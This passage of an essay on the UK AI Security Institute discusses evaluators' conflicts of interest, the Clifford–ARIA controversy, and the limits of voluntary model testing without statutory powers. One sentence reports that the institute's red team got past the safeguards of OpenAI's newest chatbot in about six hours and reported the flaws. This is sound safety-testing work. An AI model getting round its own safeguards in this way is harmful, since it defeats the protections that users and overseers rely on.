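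A long waiting period would protect that knowledge better, but it would make recruitment harder. For someone on a 24-month appointment, a year's wait would be half as long as the job. Rules about leaving also don't address an evaluator's incentives before they leave. Someone who wants a job at OpenAI might go easy on its models, or might attack them especially hard, since breaking a company's safeguards is a good way to impress its security team.

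Matt Clifford was vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board in 2023 and later advised the prime minister on AI. In 2026 he took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, called this "a clear conflict of interest". She asked the government whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having the official step aside from particular decisions.

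Onwurah did not accuse Clifford of misusing information, and ARIA does not test models for the institute. But recusal would be even more awkward for an evaluation team. Only a few companies build frontier models, so an evaluator who had to avoid one of them would miss much of the work, and a team with recruits from all of them would struggle to staff some tests.

Banning recruits from AI companies would be worse, because those recruits know how the models work and how companies test them. More openness would help, since outsiders could check whether the institute treated one company more gently than another. The institute currently shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

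### The value of testing without legal powers

The institute has its own conflict of interest, which selling shares does not remove. It needs the companies' permission to test their models, and Irving told TIME that such a voluntary system made it hard not to want to stay on good terms with them. The magazine noted that the institute could be seen as "a taxpayer-funded helper" to companies worth billions. If that is right, the government has taken people with scarce skills from other safety work to do quality control that the companies could have paid for themselves.

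The institute's leaders replied that governments need people of their own who understand AI. Leung repeated her view that a public body should make decisions about the technology, and Hogarth called AI safety work "a global public good". There is some direct evidence that the institute's tests make models safer, although neither reply provides any. Davies's red team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and reported the problems, and he told The New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds. By October 2025 the institute had tested over 30 models, according to Parallel Parliament.

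Companies have good reasons to fix a flaw that is easy to repair and embarrassing to leave, but a test result that would justify delaying a profitable model for months is a harder case. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in November 2026 that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the company and the public body disagree about safety. Nor does it guarantee that the test takes place. When the White House asked American companies to hold back new models that September, the institute went without access for 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

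MPs looked for a way to pressure companies without new powers. In 2024 a committee urged the next government to name any developers that had refused access before release, according to Rowe in *MPs on AI*. Naming them might work on companies that care about their reputation, but it could also end the cooperation the institute depends on.

Ministers have avoided promising the institute more authority. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether it would get statutory powers, the government replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). In December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory independent testing. He argued that frontier AI development was concentrated in the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to the technology if it legislated alone,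 according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

Reynolds's worry is reasonable, because a company could release a model in Britain later than elsewhere, or not at all. But avoiding legislation has not secured access either, since the 17-day interruption happened under the voluntary system.

A government that required testing by law would still need people who could run the tests and argue with a company about the results, and it could not assemble such a team in the months after the law passed. This is a good reason to employ evaluators before they have legal powers, provided they are still there when the powers arrive. Someone who began a 24-month appointment in October 2025 had less than a year left when Reynolds ruled out mandatory testing.
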